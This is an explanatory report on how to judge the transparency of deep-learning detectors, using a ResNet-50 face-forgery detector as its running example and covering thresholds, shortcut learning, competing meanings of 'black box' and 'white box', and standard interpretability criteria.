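# Is a deep-learning detector a black box or a white box? How to judge the transparency of its decision process

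## What a deep-learning detector computes

A deep-learning detector is a neural network that gives an input, such as a photograph, a recording, a file or a stretch of network traffic, a score and flags it if the score passes a fixed threshold. A flag means that the target, such as a forgery or a tumour, is probably present. People often call such a detector a black box, meaning roughly that nobody can tell why it flagged one input and passed another. A white box is the opposite. Deciding whether either term fits a given detector is harder than it sounds, partly because both have more than one meaning.

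The term "black box" is older than deep learning. Engineers at MIT's wartime radar laboratory housed amplifiers and filters in black-speckled cases, and the phrase passed from there into cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals. W. Ross Ashby devoted a chapter to it in 1956. He used the term for any system that an observer studies only through its inputs and outputs. In 1961, Norbert Wiener contrasted it with the white box, a system with a known structural plan.

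From here on, most of the explanation uses one example detector, a 50-layer network that takes a colour picture of a face, 224 pixels by 224, and labels it real or forged. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the network's design to sort everyday photographs into a thousand categories. The example detector is a composite, not an actual product, but it is realistic because developers still adapt this network to detect fakes.

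This report also discusses three other kinds of detector. A network-intrusion detector scores records of traffic, such as the size, timing and destination of packets, and flags likely attacks. A malware detector scores a program from either the bytes of its file or a log of what it does when it runs. A medical-image detector scores a scan for signs of disease.

### From photograph to score

Other software changes the picture before the network receives it. *Deepfake Forensics Adapter* (2026) follows a typical pipeline, in which a separate program finds the face, marks 81 landmarks on it, crops the image to the face and resizes the crop. The example detector does much the same and produces an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the network receives 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. These values are rescaled before they reach the network. The standard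 recipe in PyTorch's *resnet50*, a ready-made software version of the network, divides each value by 255, subtracts a fixed mean and divides by a fixed spread. A red value of 200 becomes 0.784, then (0.784 − 0.485) / 0.229, or about 1.31.

These steps are as much a part of the decision process as the network is, and they can fail independently of it. Nothing outside the crop can affect the score. If the face finder misses the face, the network scores some other part of the picture. The face-video detector in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (Miyachi and Uys, 2026), for example, falls back on the centre of the frame. *SGF-CDNet* (2026), another face-forgery detector, scores each face separately and uses the highest score for the whole frame, so a flag on a picture of six people may concern only one of them.

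The first layer takes a patch of the image, 7 pixels by 7 in three colours, which makes 147 numbers. It multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the products. It uses the same 147 weights at 112 × 112 positions across the image, and does this for each of 64 different sets of weights, called filters. The result is about 803,000 new numbers, each measuring how strongly one patch matches one filter. This takes about 118 million multiplications. After a rescaling step, an operation called the ReLU replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

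Without a nonlinear step such as the ReLU, the 50 layers would reduce to a single formula with one fixed weight for each of the 150,528 inputs, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum. Anyone could print those weights as a picture and see which pixels count towards "forged". With the ReLU, the image determines which sums are kept and which become zero. The effective weight of a given pixel changes from one photograph to the next, so no single picture can show the weights for every photograph.

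The rest of the network repeats the same idea in sixteen blocks of three layers. Each block computes new weighted sums from the previous block's numbers and adds its input back to its output, y = F(x) + x, an arrangement that He and colleagues introduced because very deep networks were hard to train without it. (They call the added link a "shortcut connection", which is unrelated to the shortcuts discussed below.) As the grid shrinks from 112 positions a side to 7, the number of filters grows, and the final block puts out 2,048 grids of 7 by 7. The network averages each grid to one number, and the resulting 2,048 numbers are the photograph's features.

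One more weighted sum turns the features into a single number z, and a squashing function, the sigmoid, turns z into a score between 0 and 1:

s = f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If z is 1.2, the score is about 0.77. *Suppressing Forgery-Specific Shortcuts for Generalizable Deepfake Detection* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the common face-forgery detector as a feature extractor followed by a classifier. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (King, 2025) finds the same two-part design in every current detector of fake speech. The extractor does almost all of the computation. The classifier is a very simple formula, but its inputs are 2,048 quantities that nobody has named.

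The network has 25,557,032 parameters (weights and other adjustable constants) in PyTorch's version. About two million of them belong to the thousand-category output layer, which a real-or-forged detector discards, so the example detector has closer to 23.5 million, or roughly 25 million. Processing one image takes 3.8 billion multiply-adds by He et al.'s count and 4.09 billion in PyTorch's slightly altered version, hence "about 4 billion". The network is small by 2026 standards. Miyachi and Uys's image detector has 1.11 billion parameters, more than forty times as many, spread over four networks whose outputs it averages.

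### The threshold

To turn the score s into a decision, someone has to pick a threshold t, and the detector flags the image if s is above t. It flags the photograph that scored 0.77 as forged if t is 0.5, but not if t is 0.8.

*SFANet* (2025) shows how much a detector's labels can depend on the threshold. In this detector, a high score means real. It did well on fakes but worse on genuine images, so its developers tried several values and lowered the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3. This changed the label of every image scoring between 0.3 and 0.5 from fake to real without changing any of the network's parameters, so the network alone does not fully explain a label.

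Miyachi and Uys got similar results. They work for BitMind, a company that sells detection, and were testing their own product, so their unflattering numbers are perhaps the more believable ones. On 814 video clips that had circulated on social media in 2024, with the threshold at 0.5, their video detector caught 224 of 385 fakes and wrongly flagged 59 of 429 genuine clips. Their image detector gave odder results on pictures in which a program had repainted only one region. A random fake from one such program, LaMa, had about a 98% chance of outscoring a random genuine image, but the detector flagged just 41% of LaMa's fakes because the rest scored under 0.5.

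A lower threshold could fix this for one kind of forgery, but it would also flag more genuine material. King holds that a speech detector will label some real recordings as fake wherever the operator sets the threshold.

The sigmoid only guarantees that a score falls between 0 and 1, so a score of 0.77 does not necessarily mean a 77% chance of forgery. Miyachi and Uys left their scores uncorrected and measured the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. The gap was between 3 and 9 percentage points on most ordinary test sets, but 48 points on a large collection of face swaps, many of them compressed or shrunk.

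### Where the parameters come from

No one types in the 25 million parameters. They start as random numbers, or as numbers left over from an earlier task, and training adjusts them using images that people have already labelled: y = 1 for forged, y = 0 for real. For each image the training program computes the score and then a penalty, the loss. The usual one for a two-way choice, which *Deepfake Detection Generalization with Diffusion Noise* (2026) also uses, is the binary cross-entropy:

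L = −[y ln s + (1 − y) ln(1 − s)]

For the earlier score of 0.77, the loss is about 0.26 if the image is forged. If it is genuine, the loss is about 1.46, because the score is far from the correct value of 0. The slope of the loss with respect to z is s − y, which is 0.77 for the genuine image and −0.23 for the forged one, so training pushes z down in the first case and, less strongly, up in the second. The program works backward through the layers from this slope to calculate one for every parameter, then changes each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss.

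Training repeats this step many times. Kaiming He and colleagues trained on 1.28 million photographs for up to 600,000 steps, averaging the slopes over a batch of 256 images at each step. Makers of forgery detectors rarely start from scratch. *Fourier-Based GAN Fingerprint Detection using ResNet50* (2025) starts with the 50-layer network already trained on everyday photographs and continues training it on only 7,000 images, half real and half generated. *EfficientNet-Based Multi-Class Detection of Real, Deepfake, and Plastic Surgery Faces* (2025) reports that training on faces adjusted only the 4,098 parameters in the last layer, out of 23,591,810 in the whole network.

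The developers chose the layout of the network, the images, the labels, the loss and the threshold, but not the rule that separates forged faces from real ones. They generally could not have written that rule down. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that the intended solution to a complex problem is mostly impossible to formalise, which is why people estimate it from examples. Wiener's white box was a system with a known plan. The example detector has such a plan for its layout, down to the size of every filter, but not for the values of its 25 million parameters.

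### Shortcuts

Training favors any rule that gets the labels right, including rules the designers would not want. Suppose that every forged face in the training set came from one phone app that leaves a pale square a few pixels wide in the bottom corner, and that no genuine face has this square. A network that responds to the square and ignores the face will reach a loss near zero. It will also score very well on the test set if the developers made that set in the usual way, by holding back a random share of the same collection. But it will miss forgeries from an app that leaves no square, and it will flag a real portrait with a pale sticker in the corner.

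The square is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with what the detector is meant to detect. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder test conditions. They give a medical example similar to the invented one. A classifier detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and could guess the diagnosis fairly well from that hospital's usual rate of pneumonia.

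King notes that in two well-known collections of real and synthetic speech, the real recordings tended to have longer silences at the beginning and end, so a detector could score well from the silence alone. For generated images, *How Noise Benefits AI-generated Image Detection* (2025) cites earlier work that traced dataset biases to JPEG compression and image resolution, and adds that correcting the known biases leaves the unknown ones in place.

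Wang and colleagues use "shortcut" more broadly, to include cues that distinguish one forgery method from another. They isolated these cues from the rest of a detector's features and tried to tell real from fake using them alone. Most of the accuracy remained on the category of forgery in the training set, but it fell sharply on three other categories. Unlike a pale square or a hospital token, the trace of a particular face-swapping program does have something to do with forgery, though it has little to do with the output of other programs. Whether relying on it counts as a fault seems to depend on what the detector's owner promised it would catch.

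In each of these cases, accuracy on familiar data looked fine. A test score cannot show whether a detector responds to signs of forgery or to the corner of the frame unless the test was designed to vary the corner.

### Who asks, and why

Developers are the first to ask how a detector reaches its decisions, usually because something has gone wrong. For example, a detector that did well in the laboratory might miss half the fakes in use, and its developer would want to know which cue it depends on in order to collect better images or retrain it. Developers can read any of the model's parameters but have trouble interpreting them.

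An analyst handling alerts has to separate forgeries from false alarms quickly, and a score alone gives little help. When Miyachi and Uys set the threshold so that their image detector wrongly flagged 1% of genuine pictures, it caught 58% of the fakes in a collection from social media. If that detector screened 10,000 genuine pictures and 100 forged ones, it would raise about 158 alerts, and 100 of them would be false. King similarly argues that users mostly need the reasons for a particular decision, while a look inside the system is more useful to the people who build it.

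*Além do Desempenho* (Lopes, Laroca and Grégio, 2025), a study of the reliability of deepfake detectors, calls interpretability essential in security work, legal proceedings and digital forensics, and repeats the common complaint that deep networks are black boxes. The paper has in mind justifications that point to specific features of an image, such as blurred edges or inconsistent lighting in a particular place. A judge can ask an expert about a claim like that and the other side can dispute it, whereas someone whose genuine video scored 0.77 has no comparable claim to dispute.

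## Settling what "black box" and "white box" mean

Suppose an expert tells the judge that the example detector is a black box, and the company selling it answers that anyone can download its parameters. They disagree only about what "black box" means. The expert uses it for a network that nobody understands, and the company uses it for one that is kept secret. An assessor (anyone who has to judge a detector's transparency) can avoid this kind of argument by settling the exact question before examining the code. The question has to define "black box", name the part of the decision process that should be transparent, and say who should be able to understand it.

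### Five meanings

"Black box", used without qualification, usually means a model whose workings people cannot understand even if they can inspect every part of it. The example detector fits this definition because its developers can print all of its roughly 25 million parameters and still not know why it scores one face as forged and another as real.

Lawyers, customers and security testers often use "black box" in a simpler sense, to mean that the observer isn't allowed to see the model's code or parameters. In this sense, the answer depends on who is looking. A detector that a company rents out over the internet is a black box to the customer and a white box to the company's engineers.

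The terms also describe methods for explaining a model. A "black-box explainer" only sends inputs to the model and records the outputs. To explain the score of 0.77, it might grey out one patch of the photograph at a time and rerun the detector. If the score drops to 0.4 when the patch covers the mouth, the mouth contributed to the score. *Black-Box Techniques* describes methods of this type, including one that changes input features individually, or marks them as missing, to see which ones affect the result. A "white-box explainer" reads the network's internals. Typically it extends the backward calculation that training uses to find a slope for every parameter, continuing it to the pixels. This gives the change in the score for a slight change in each pixel. An analyst who has the parameters can use both kinds on the example detector, and the choice does not alter how transparent the detector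 is.

Some papers instead name the explanation method after the model it explains. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) calls every post-hoc explanation (one produced by a separate procedure after training) a black-box explanation. *Explainable Intrusion Detection Systems (X-IDS)* (Neupane, Ables and colleagues, 2022) lists Grad-CAM among its "black box approaches", although Grad-CAM uses the network's gradients and would be called a white-box explainer elsewhere. Bodria and colleagues also use clearer terms, "model-agnostic" for methods that work on any model and "model-specific" for methods that work on only one type.

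In research on detecting machine-written text, "white-box" and "black-box" describe a detector's access to the language model that may have written the text. A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and choosing among the likely ones. A "white-box" detector can read those probabilities and check whether the text consists of words that the model rated as likely. A "black-box" detector has no such access and can at best collect samples of the model's writing. A "white-box" text detector may therefore itself be a network that nobody understands. A detector of swapped faces would be "white-box" in this sense if its developers had the inner workings of the face-swapping program.

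In engineering, the terms describe where a model comes from. Suppose an engineer wants to predict how a tank of hot water cools. A model derived from the physics is a white box, a curve fitted to past temperature readings is a black box, and an equation taken from physics with constants estimated from readings is a grey box. By this standard, every detector trained on labelled examples is a black box, even a decision tree small enough to read in full. A forgery check that compares the shadows on a face with the direction of the light, using a tolerance tuned on real photographs, would be a grey box. Of the five usages, this is the closest to Wiener's white box, with its known structural plan. It is also the most likely to cause a misunderstanding between an engineer and a data scientist, because the data scientist would call the small decision tree a white box.

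### Access and understanding

People most often confuse two meanings of "black box", secrecy and incomprehensibility, partly because well-known definitions combine them. *A Survey of Methods for Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) defines a black box predictor as a model whose inner workings are "either unknown to the observer or they are known but uninterpretable by humans". The secrecy half appears to have been a late addition. The preprint called a model a black box because humans cannot understand its reasoning and its output gives no clue to that reasoning. *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues, 2018), by an overlapping group of researchers, likewise describes a decision model that is "either not comprehensible to stakeholders, or secret".

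Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes the same two conditions but treats them as separate types of black box. One is a function "too complicated for any human to comprehend", and the other is a proprietary function. She adds that some models are both and that the consequences differ.

Rudin's version is more useful to an assessor because secrecy and incomprehensibility have different remedies. A court can end secrecy, at least for itself, by ordering a company to hand over its code, but no order can make 25 million parameters comprehensible. Reporting only that a detector "is a black box" in Guidotti and colleagues' sense does not tell the reader which remedy to try. Their combined definition is also easy to use carelessly. Neupane and colleagues quote it in full, then say that making a black box explainable takes techniques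 that draw on its outputs or its inner logic, but an observer whom the owner has locked out does not have access to the inner logic.

Separating access from understanding gives four combinations:

| | People can understand the model | People cannot understand the model |
|---|---|---|
| **The observer can see inside** | A detector with five published rules | An open-weight network, such as the example detector with its parameters online |
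| **The observer cannot see inside** | A detector with five secret rules | A company's deep network behind a paid web service |

A model is "open-weight" if anyone may download its parameters. Rudin points out that when a complicated model is public, people at least know its variables and its form, and can try to analyse its parts. Knowing that a credit model uses age is already informative, but knowing that the example detector uses 150,528 colour values hardly helps anyone.

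The secret five-rule detector might flag a network connection as an intrusion if it makes more than 20 failed logins in a minute, sends more than 40,000 bytes to an unknown address, and so on. The owner may have a good reason to keep the rules secret, since an attacker who knew the limits could stay just under them. But anyone who saw the rules would understand them within a minute.

Rudin thinks COMPAS is a real model of this kind. Courts in the United States use this proprietary score to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Rudin says that a three-rule model using only age and the number of past crimes is equally accurate, and that there is evidence the COMPAS formula is not complicated either. She also reports that the score ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and suspects that many judges do not know this. If she is right, their misunderstanding comes entirely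 from secrecy, because they could have seen the omission in a published formula.

Access also comes in degrees. In their preprint, Guidotti and colleagues ask, but do not answer, whether the observer can query the model at will or only has a fixed set of past decisions, and whether the observer knows all the features the model uses. Both questions matter a great deal for simple models. Suppose a customer can send test connections to the five-rule detector and varies only the number of bytes, which can be anything from 0 to 65,535. By trying the middle of the range and discarding half of it each time, the customer finds the exact limit in 16 queries. Rudin notes that a company has an incentive to make a secret model complicated, because a sparse one is easy to reverse-engineer. Secrecy can therefore encourage complexity even where the task does not need it. A patient outsider could also use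 queries to train an imitation of the example detector, but the imitation would be another network that nobody understands.

### Which part somebody should understand

Because the question concerns understanding, the assessor has to decide what there is to understand. The most useful breakdown comes from the philosopher of science Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*. She sets aside secrecy and the difficulties of laypeople, and considers only the opacity that troubles skilled people who have full access. She divides transparency into functional, structural and run transparency.

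Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm as a whole, meaning the high-level rules that turn an input into an output. Creel notes that a machine-learning system has at least two algorithms, one that does the training and one that training produces. For the example detector, the training algorithm is well known, but the learned rule is not. An investigator who showed that the network flags any image with a pale square in the bottom corner would be providing functional transparency.

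Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm, which requires more than being able to read the code. Creel gives an example from cosmology. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey computed the same quantity with two standard software packages, compared the results, and found coding errors that the field had not known about.

The example detector's code is short, and its layout is public. Creel argues that a map of the components does not help much when they are as tiny, simple and numerous as the units of a deep network. Given the parameters and a photograph, a computer can trace every number through the layers, so people know how the code works in that limited sense. But without further analysis, they cannot say how much each unit contributed to the score, or why a second network with the same layout would label some faces differently.

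Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, including the hardware and the input data. Creel mentions telescopes carried by balloons, in which cosmic rays can flip individual bits of stored data. Reading the program would not reveal this. The example detector can also go wrong in more ordinary ways. Some image software stores colours in the order blue, green, red, while the network needs red first. If a programmer overlooks this, the network scores a face with blue skin and gives no error message. To find the mistake, somebody has to look at the numbers that went into the network.

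Run transparency is also the easiest form to obtain, since the operator only needs to save the original file, the crop, the software versions, the score and the threshold for each decision. Creel argues that the three forms are independent, and the example detector supports this, because an operator can have complete records of every run while the learned rule remains unknown.

The forms of transparency can overlap. Creel describes how Google researchers generated images of what a network associated with the label "dumbbell" and found that the dumbbells had arms attached. She classes this as a gain in run transparency because it revealed that the training photographs tended to include an arm. It could also count as functional transparency, since it reveals part of the rule the network learned. An assessor can report such a finding without deciding which form it belongs to.

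Creel developed the division partly in response to philosophers who had given up on transparency for some systems. She quotes Paul Humphreys as saying that where opacity cannot be removed, scientists should stop insisting on transparency and improve their models by trial and error. She answers that people can often get the one form of transparency they need. Someone disputing a single flag should probably ask for the records of that run first. A developer who wants to know why the detector misses half the fakes needs to learn something about the rule, which even perfect records will not show.

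### One decision or all of them

Guidotti and colleagues distinguish global interpretability, where people can follow the reasoning behind every possible output, from local interpretability, where they can understand only the reasons for a particular decision. Creel argues that understanding one decision may not bring people closer to understanding the model, because that decision may just happen to follow the simplest path. Her example is a program in which the only path anyone can trace is the one that immediately produces an error message. Similarly, if the example detector receives a picture of a tree and its face finder finds no face, people can understand the result without learning anything about how the network classifies faces.

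Conversely, Rudin describes models that are too long to take in as a whole but give short reasons. A bank's model might consist of several hundred conditions, each sufficient to refuse a loan. The bank then needs to show a rejected applicant only the condition that applied, such as a recent missed payment combined with a high share of overdue debts. Rudin assumes that nobody asks for the reasons behind an approval. This assumption fails for a detector. An intrusion detector built in the same way could justify each alert with a single condition, but after a missed attack the investigator would have to find out why none of the several hundred conditions applied.

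The example detector is hard to classify under this scheme. Because of the ReLU, its effective weights change from one photograph to the next. For any one photograph, though, the pattern of zeros is fixed, and the network reduces to a single weighted sum plus a constant. An analyst can therefore calculate an exact weight for each of the 150,528 inputs. The weights and the constant fully describe the arithmetic behind that photograph's score, but they apply only to that photograph and nearly identical ones. They are also a poor explanation, because no one could dispute in court a reason such as "the green value of pixel 31,204 counted for 0.0007."

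The assessor also has to say whether the question covers the network alone or the whole process from input file to flag. COMPAS shows why this matters even for simple formulas. Rudin thinks its formula is not complicated, but it depends on more than 130 factors, many of which people enter by hand. She calculates that if they mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of all questionnaires will contain a mistake. A judge could understand the formula and still not know that a typing error had changed a defendant's score.

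A pipeline can also look more transparent than it is. Suppose a company replaces the last step of the example detector, the weighted sum of 2,048 features, with five rules such as "flag the image if feature 1,377 is above 0.4 and feature 12 is below 0.1". The rule is easy to follow, but nobody knows what feature 1,377 measures. Guidotti and colleagues remark that definitions of interpretability rest on the unstated assumption that the terms in an explanation need no further explanation. Here the features do need explaining, and the company's "white box" is only the last and smallest part of the process. Mixed designs of this general kind are not unusual. Neupane and colleagues put hybrid intrusion detectors, which include combinations of white-box and black-box components, in a category of their own.

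### Transparent to whom

Most authors accept that transparency depends to some extent on the audience. Guidotti and colleagues point to the user's expertise and available time. Someone responding to a disaster needs a simple explanation, while a loan officer can study a longer one, and a specialist may prefer a larger model to a smaller one. Humphreys, whom Creel quotes, defines a process as opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its relevant elements. By this definition, a detector could be opaque to a judge but transparent to an engineer, or it could become transparent after ten years of research. Neupane and colleagues go further and write that whether an explanation makes something clear is "entirely dependent on the audience".

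But if a detector only has to be transparent to somebody, its seller can choose the audience, and the word "transparent" rules out almost nothing. The secret five-rule detector is transparent to the people who wrote it. A heat map that analysts like would make any network transparent to those analysts, even if it had little to do with what the network computed. Rudin comes close to this objection when she warns that poor explanations can undermine even a legal right to an explanation, because nobody has made clear what counts as a viable one. She does not offer a universal standard, though. She says interpretability varies by field and allows that a model may qualify as interpretable because its restricted form makes it useful to someone.

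The objection holds against the loose version of the view but not against a stricter one. Guidotti and colleagues describe an explanation as an interface that must be both comprehensible to humans and an accurate proxy for the decision maker. Only comprehensibility varies with the audience. A heat map that misrepresents the network does so for both the judge and the developer, however clear either of them finds it.

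An assessor can also test comprehensibility rather than rely on opinion alone. The assessor names the audience in advance and then, for example, asks analysts to predict the detector's output on new images. When Guidotti and colleagues surveyed the field in 2018, they found only a few experiments on even a simpler measure, how long people take to understand an explanation. Many researchers instead used the model's size as a stand-in for its complexity.

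Neupane and colleagues define white-box models as those whose results are easy to understand, typically for an expert in the field. They then say that in practice the term refers to the kinds of model that were popular before neural networks took over. Their list includes self-organising maps, which are themselves a type of neural network, and non-parametric regression, which they say is less interpretable than the parametric kind. Without a test for how easy a model is to understand, the label describes only the type of model. A rule list with 10,000 rules would then count as a white box, although no expert could hold it in mind.

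The choice of audience also makes only a limited difference. The example detector's learned rule is opaque to every audience, because not even the developers know it. The choice matters more for the detector's run records, which an examiner can read and a juror probably cannot, and for simple models whose owners keep them secret.

The assessor can now write the question down. In the court case, it might be whether an independent forensic examiner who has the parameters, the code and the saved records can explain why the whole process flagged this video, in terms that the other side's expert can check. A developer might instead ask whether the team can state which cues the network relies on across all the forgeries it is supposed to catch, and the same detector could pass one test and fail the other.

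### Explainability and interpretability

The assessor will then have to read what other people have written about the detector, where two of the most common words, "interpretability" and "explainability", have no stable meaning. Neupane and colleagues repeat an earlier complaint that authors wrongly use the two interchangeably. Bodria and colleagues report a usage in which interpretability is a passive characteristic of a model, the degree to which it makes sense to a human observer, while explainability covers any action taken to clarify the model's internal workings. Their own definitions are much harder to tell apart. They define interpretability as the ability to explain or give meaning in understandable terms, and explainability as the ability to provide a valid explanation.

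King defines the terms differently in a report on speech deepfakes (revised in 2026). Explainability means being able to understand the reasons for a decision without necessarily looking inside the system, and interpretability means looking inside to see how the system reached it. Suppose a developer probes the 2,048 features to find out what each one measures. King would call this work on interpretability, but in the usage that Bodria and colleagues report, it is work on explainability because it is an action that clarifies internal workings.

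The difference affects what a seller can claim. King's example of a more explainable detector is one that labels a recording as fake and gives as its reason that the speech came from a particular voice-conversion program and a particular source speaker. King adds that the systems that identify the program and the speaker need not be interpretable. A face-forgery detector could do the same by naming the face-swapping program behind each flagged image. This would help an analyst and be a step towards explainability in King's sense, but the reason would come from a second classifier, which may be as much of a black box as the first. A buyer would therefore be wrong to assume that "explainable" meant people could follow the detector's computation.

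## Testing a detector against the standard criteria

Once the question is written down, the assessor can test the detector against the usual criteria, which come from *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016). Lipton complained that researchers kept calling models interpretable without saying what they meant. He separated transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, and divided transparency into three properties.

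A model is simulatable if a person can use its parameters to work through every calculation for an input in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Lipton's example is a step in a decision tree (a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a label) that reads "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Lipton uses "algorithmic transparency" for a property of the training procedure. For example, a linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results, and its training provably reaches a single solution, even on new data.

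*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez et al., 2019), a survey of about 400 works, keeps Lipton's names for the properties but nests them, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and every decomposable model is also algorithmically transparent. It also redefines algorithmic transparency as the user's ability to understand how the model gets from an input to an output.

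The nesting doesn't hold under Lipton's definitions. The company replaced the example detector's last step with five rules about unnamed features. Anyone given the features can apply those rules in seconds, so that step is simulatable, but it isn't decomposable. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues could reply that a person has to be able to reason about a simulatable model, not just do its arithmetic. That stricter definition of simulatability would preserve the nesting, but an assessor who has only checked the arithmetic would still have to check what the features mean.

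The new definition of algorithmic transparency has a different problem, because the survey's argument for it is still about training. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues call linear models transparent because people can understand their error surface, and deep networks opaque because nobody can fully observe theirs. An error surface gives the loss for every possible setting of the parameters. It helps explain how training found the final parameters, but a finished detector does not use it to score a photograph.

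Their survey also gives a much-simplified rating of each type of model. Six types can meet all three criteria: linear and logistic regression, decision trees, rule learners, Bayesian models, k-nearest neighbours (which labels a case by a vote of the most similar stored examples) and generalised additive models (which add up a separate curve for each input). Tree ensembles, support vector machines and multi-layer, convolutional and recurrent neural networks meet none, and the survey lists post-hoc explanation as "needed" for all of them. The example detector is a convolutional network, so it meets none of the criteria.

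For the six transparent types, the rating depends on the model's size. A small tree is simulatable, a larger one is only decomposable, and a very large one with complicated features is only algorithmically transparent. Neural networks fail at any size, although the survey's text describes a network with a single perceptron, or artificial neuron, as simulatable.

### Applying the criteria to the example detector

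The example detector needs about 4 billion multiply-adds to score one photograph. A person doing one per second without a break would take about 127 years. The first layer alone would take almost four years. The last step, the weighted sum of 2,048 features, would take only 34 minutes, but a computer would first have to calculate those features.

Lipton concedes that "reasonable" time is subjective, but he argues that human limits keep the disagreement to several orders of magnitude. Suppose the strictest assessor allows one minute and the most lenient allows a month of continuous work, about 43,000 times as long. The example detector exceeds the lenient limit by a factor of more than 1,500, so it fails under both.

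Decomposability takes more judgement because some parts of the detector, such as the colour values and the individual multiplications, have plain meanings, but most of the parameters and the 2,048 features do not. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues require that people can understand every part without additional tools. A developer who needs a second program to find out what a feature responds to has therefore not shown that the detector is decomposable.

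Lipton, discussing algorithmic transparency as he defines it, says that the training methods for deep networks clearly work, but that nobody understands how, or can guarantee in advance that they will work on a new problem. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, distinguish prediction opacity, where people do not know what patterns a trained network has picked up, from learning opacity, where they do not understand how its parameters changed during training. Even designers with full access to the training process face learning opacity.

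Stein and Raidl trace this opacity to three properties that neural-network training shares with complex systems in nature. The outcome is sensitive to the random numbers that training starts from. Training involves feedback, since the current parameters determine the slope of the loss, which determines the next parameters. The outcome also depends heavily on the training data. Stein and Raidl argue that removing these properties would fundamentally change how networks learn, so some of the opacity may be irreducible. If they are right, even a seller who hands over every record of the training run can't make the example detector algorithmically transparent in Lipton's sense.

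Algorithmic transparency is of limited help to someone disputing a flag. If the developers leave the rest of the network as it is and train only the last layer on faces, with a small penalty on large weights, the loss has a single lowest point, and they can prove that training will approach it. This stage of training is algorithmically transparent, but the detector still bases its score on 2,048 unnamed features. Conversely, the usual program for building a decision tree picks whichever question looks best at each step, which doesn't guarantee the best possible tree, but people can still read the result if it is small.

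Lipton's version is more useful to a developer who has to retrain a detector every month without checking each new model by hand. The version in Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' survey is closer to what a court needs, but it is ambiguous. It requires that people be able to explore the model fully by mathematical analysis. An analyst with the parameters can write down every equation in the example detector, but can't use them to establish how it treats forged faces in general. The detector passes if having the equations is enough and fails if the analysis must produce general conclusions, so anyone who uses the term in a report should state which meaning they intend.

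A detector that fails all three tests may still be reliable. Lipton points out that humans fail them too. A forensic examiner can't list the steps by which her brain recognised a forgery, although she can give reasons that a lawyer can question.

### Small trees, large trees and small networks

A network-intrusion detector that is a decision tree of depth 5 applies at most five tests to any connection. The first might be whether there were more than 20 failed logins in the last minute. If there were, the next might be whether the connection sent more than 40,000 bytes, and so on until the tree reaches "attack" or "normal". An analyst can work out the result for one connection in a few seconds. The whole tree has at most 31 tests and fits on a page.

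This tree is simulatable. It is also decomposable if its inputs are named measurements, but often they aren't. Neupane and colleagues describe principal component analysis as the most common way to extract features from intrusion data. It replaces the original measurements with a smaller number of weighted mixtures of them. A tree trained on these mixtures might test whether component 3 is above 1.7, where component 3 combines login counts, packet sizes and dozens of other quantities. The tree would be no harder to simulate, but it would no longer be decomposable.

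A tree with 100,000 nodes (questions and final labels together) has about 50,000 questions. If the tree is well balanced, any one connection passes through only about 16 of them, so the analyst can get an answer in well under a minute. Reading every question at one per second would take almost 14 hours, and nobody would remember them all. Lipton accounts for this difference by suggesting that simulatability may have two subtypes, one based on the size of the whole model and the other on the work needed to process a single input.

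He also claims that a deep enough tree could be less transparent than a fairly compact neural network. One test case is a network with ten named traffic measurements as inputs, five hidden units and one output. It has 61 parameters and needs 55 multiply-adds for each traffic connection it checks, plus a few additions and other small steps.

| Detector | Main steps for one input | Time at one step per second | Size of the whole model | Do the parts have plain meanings? |
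|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree of depth 5 | Up to 5 questions | 5 seconds | Up to 31 questions | Yes, if the inputs are named |
| Tree with 100,000 nodes | About 16 questions, if balanced | 16 seconds | About 50,000 questions | Each question does |
| Small network | 55 multiply-adds | About 1 minute | 61 parameters | The inputs do, the middle units may not |
| Example detector | About 4 billion multiply-adds | About 127 years | Roughly 25 million parameters | Mostly not |

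Lipton is right about size, since a person can take in 61 numbers far more easily than 50,000 questions. But the large tree is still quicker to work through for a single connection. It is also more decomposable, because each of its questions makes sense alone, whereas a middle unit of the network mixes all ten measurements. That advantage is smaller than it looks, because "bytes sent" could appear in thousands of the tree's questions, each with a different limit, and no analyst could say what effect sending more bytes has overall.

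### Sorting detectors by type of model

Neupane and colleagues do not apply these tests in their survey. They classify regression, rule-based methods (including decision trees), clustering, and statistical and probabilistic methods as white boxes. They mention some conditions, for instance that trees have Lipton's three properties "in their simplest form" and that the weights of a linear regression can explain its predictions when there are few features. But their classification has no size limit, so the tree with 100,000 nodes counts as a white box and the small network as a black box.

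A detector may also be labeled a white box or black box because of something other than the model that makes the decision. The survey classifies one detector of malware and processor attacks as regression, and therefore as a white box. According to the survey, the detector's developers trained a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote), a single decision tree and a neural network, then altered these models' outputs and fitted regressions to the results to find out which measurements mattered. The regressions explain the models after the fact, so if the neural network raises the alert, it is a mistake to call the whole system a white box.

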